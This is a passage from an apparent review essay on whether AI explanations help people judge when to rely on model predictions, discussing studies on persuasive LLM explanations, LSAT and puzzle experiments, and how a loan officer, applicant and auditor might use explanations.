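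Making an explanation more persuasive doesn't seem to help people judge when to rely on a prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a short table of facts whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. GPT-4o supplied predictions, either alone or with neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations. The explanations made people follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong, and did not meaningfully change people's accuracy.

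Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result so far in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that six answers were right and four wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
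| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, people were more accurate than the model itself, which was right 60 per cent of the time. They got better at both accepting right answers and correcting wrong ones, so the explanations helped them judge when to rely on the model and did not just persuade them to agree with it. They still missed more than half of the errors, and only 20 people saw each version, so the result needs repeating.

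The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people pick the missing panel of a pattern. In one study, 27 people scored 37.0 per cent alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing a model's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

### How well the verification account holds up

Most of these results fit Fok and Weld's account. People can't confirm from a table of facts that a student will pass, but they can divide 213 million by 430 million. The LSAT result also fits if people can check each step of an argument against the question.

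However, Fok and Weld had classified the experts' LSAT explanations in Bansal's experiment as not letting people verify the answer. Cohen and colleagues reused those explanations and found that they helped much less than ChatGPT-5's. Perhaps ChatGPT-5's were easier to check, but nobody measured that. If researchers decide which explanations people can check after seeing which ones helped, no result could contradict the idea that checkable explanations help. To test it, they would have to measure separately how quickly and how accurately people check an answer with and without the explanation. The maze studies came closest, because the researchers planned in advance how the effort of checking would vary.

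In the meal experiment, the screen listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, so people could have compared the list with the photograph and noticed the missing rice, but most did not. People therefore need a reason to check as well as the ability to do it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model's step-by-step reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Missing steps were the hardest flaws to notice.

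Measuring trust is also a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. More trust is desirable only if people trust correct outputs more than wrong ones, and most of the experiments above show them trusting both. The account seems to be a sound guide to which explanations can help people catch errors, but it doesn't predict how many people will use those explanations.

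### What a loan officer can check

A loan officer can't verify a predicted 31 per cent risk of default. Fok and Weld describe two borrowers with identical applications, for whom a model makes the same prediction. If one defaults and the other repays, relying on the model was right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the borrowers apart. They suggest judging the decision-maker's strategy instead of the outcome. By that standard, a person should rely on the model when it can be expected to do better than they would, given what is known at the time.

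If the network predicts defaults better than the bank's staff do, the officer should therefore usually accept its figure. The officer should depart from it when they know something that the network wasn't given, such as the double car loan or a better-paid job that starts next month. An explanation can help the officer find a wrong or missing fact behind the forecast, but it can't help confirm the forecast.

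Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters less than whether it lets people verify the answer. The maze paths support this view. They helped people catch errors even though the researchers drew them and they described no AI's reasoning. By contrast, the heat maps over the bones apparently showed what the biased model had responded to but barely helped the clinicians.

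The loan officer can check the facts in the file but not whether the network's decision is right, so the explanation has to identify the facts that led to the decision. If the debts caused the refusal but the explanation cites the address, the officer will confirm the address and miss that a loan was entered twice. A separate program that flags duplicate loans would catch this error without explaining the network, but someone has to anticipate the error to write the program.

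People are unlikely to notice when an explanation is unfaithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which participants rated answers with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones when they saw the two kinds separately.

### The officer, the applicant and the auditor

The loan officer's screen should show the evidence next to each reason for a prediction. Beside "existing debts", it could list every loan with its lender, start date and monthly payment, so that the officer can easily notice two identical car loans.

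An explanation for denying a loan could also show the best case for approving it. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a maze where the task is to find the nearest of three exits. People can check the answer if they see the paths to all three exits, but not if they see only one. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar by highlighting evidence for both possible answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

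The screen should also show uncertainty, mainly so officers know where to spend their time. The evidence that showing it improves individual decisions is mixed. In a second visual-puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent of a model's errors, compared with 16.2 per cent for those who saw explanations, but the difference was not quite significant. On the LSAT, probabilities did not improve accuracy. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* gives a reason from earlier research: a confidence score can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

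Using the model's uncertainty to decide whether the model or the person answers may be more effective. Cohen and colleagues calculated what accuracy in the puzzle study would have been if the model's answer had been used whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and the person's answer had been used otherwise. It would have been 69.5 per cent instead of 60.5. They calculated this afterwards from the same participants' answers, so the result may not carry over to new cases. A bank could test this by sending officers only the close decisions and having them record their own view before they see the network's figure.

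The applicant doesn't need to judge how accurate the network is. The refusal letter should give the main reasons, the data behind them and a counterfactual the bank has tested. The applicant is often the best person to spot an error in the data, such as the double car loan. In a study of 118 people described in the review of medical imaging, counterfactuals did better than LIME and another scoring method on understanding, trust and satisfaction, though the participants weren't experts. A fluent paragraph defending the refusal would be worse than a short list if it discouraged the applicant from looking at the figures.

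An auditor needs faithful explanations of many decisions, the results of the tests on them, and enough access to run altered applications through the network. Like Ghassemi and colleagues, Fok and Weld expect explanations to be more useful for auditing than for individual decisions. With the biased pneumonia model, for example, a doctor who sees one heat map highlighting the bones may not think it important, but an auditor who compares several hundred could notice that the maps repeatedly highlight the bones in patients over 80.
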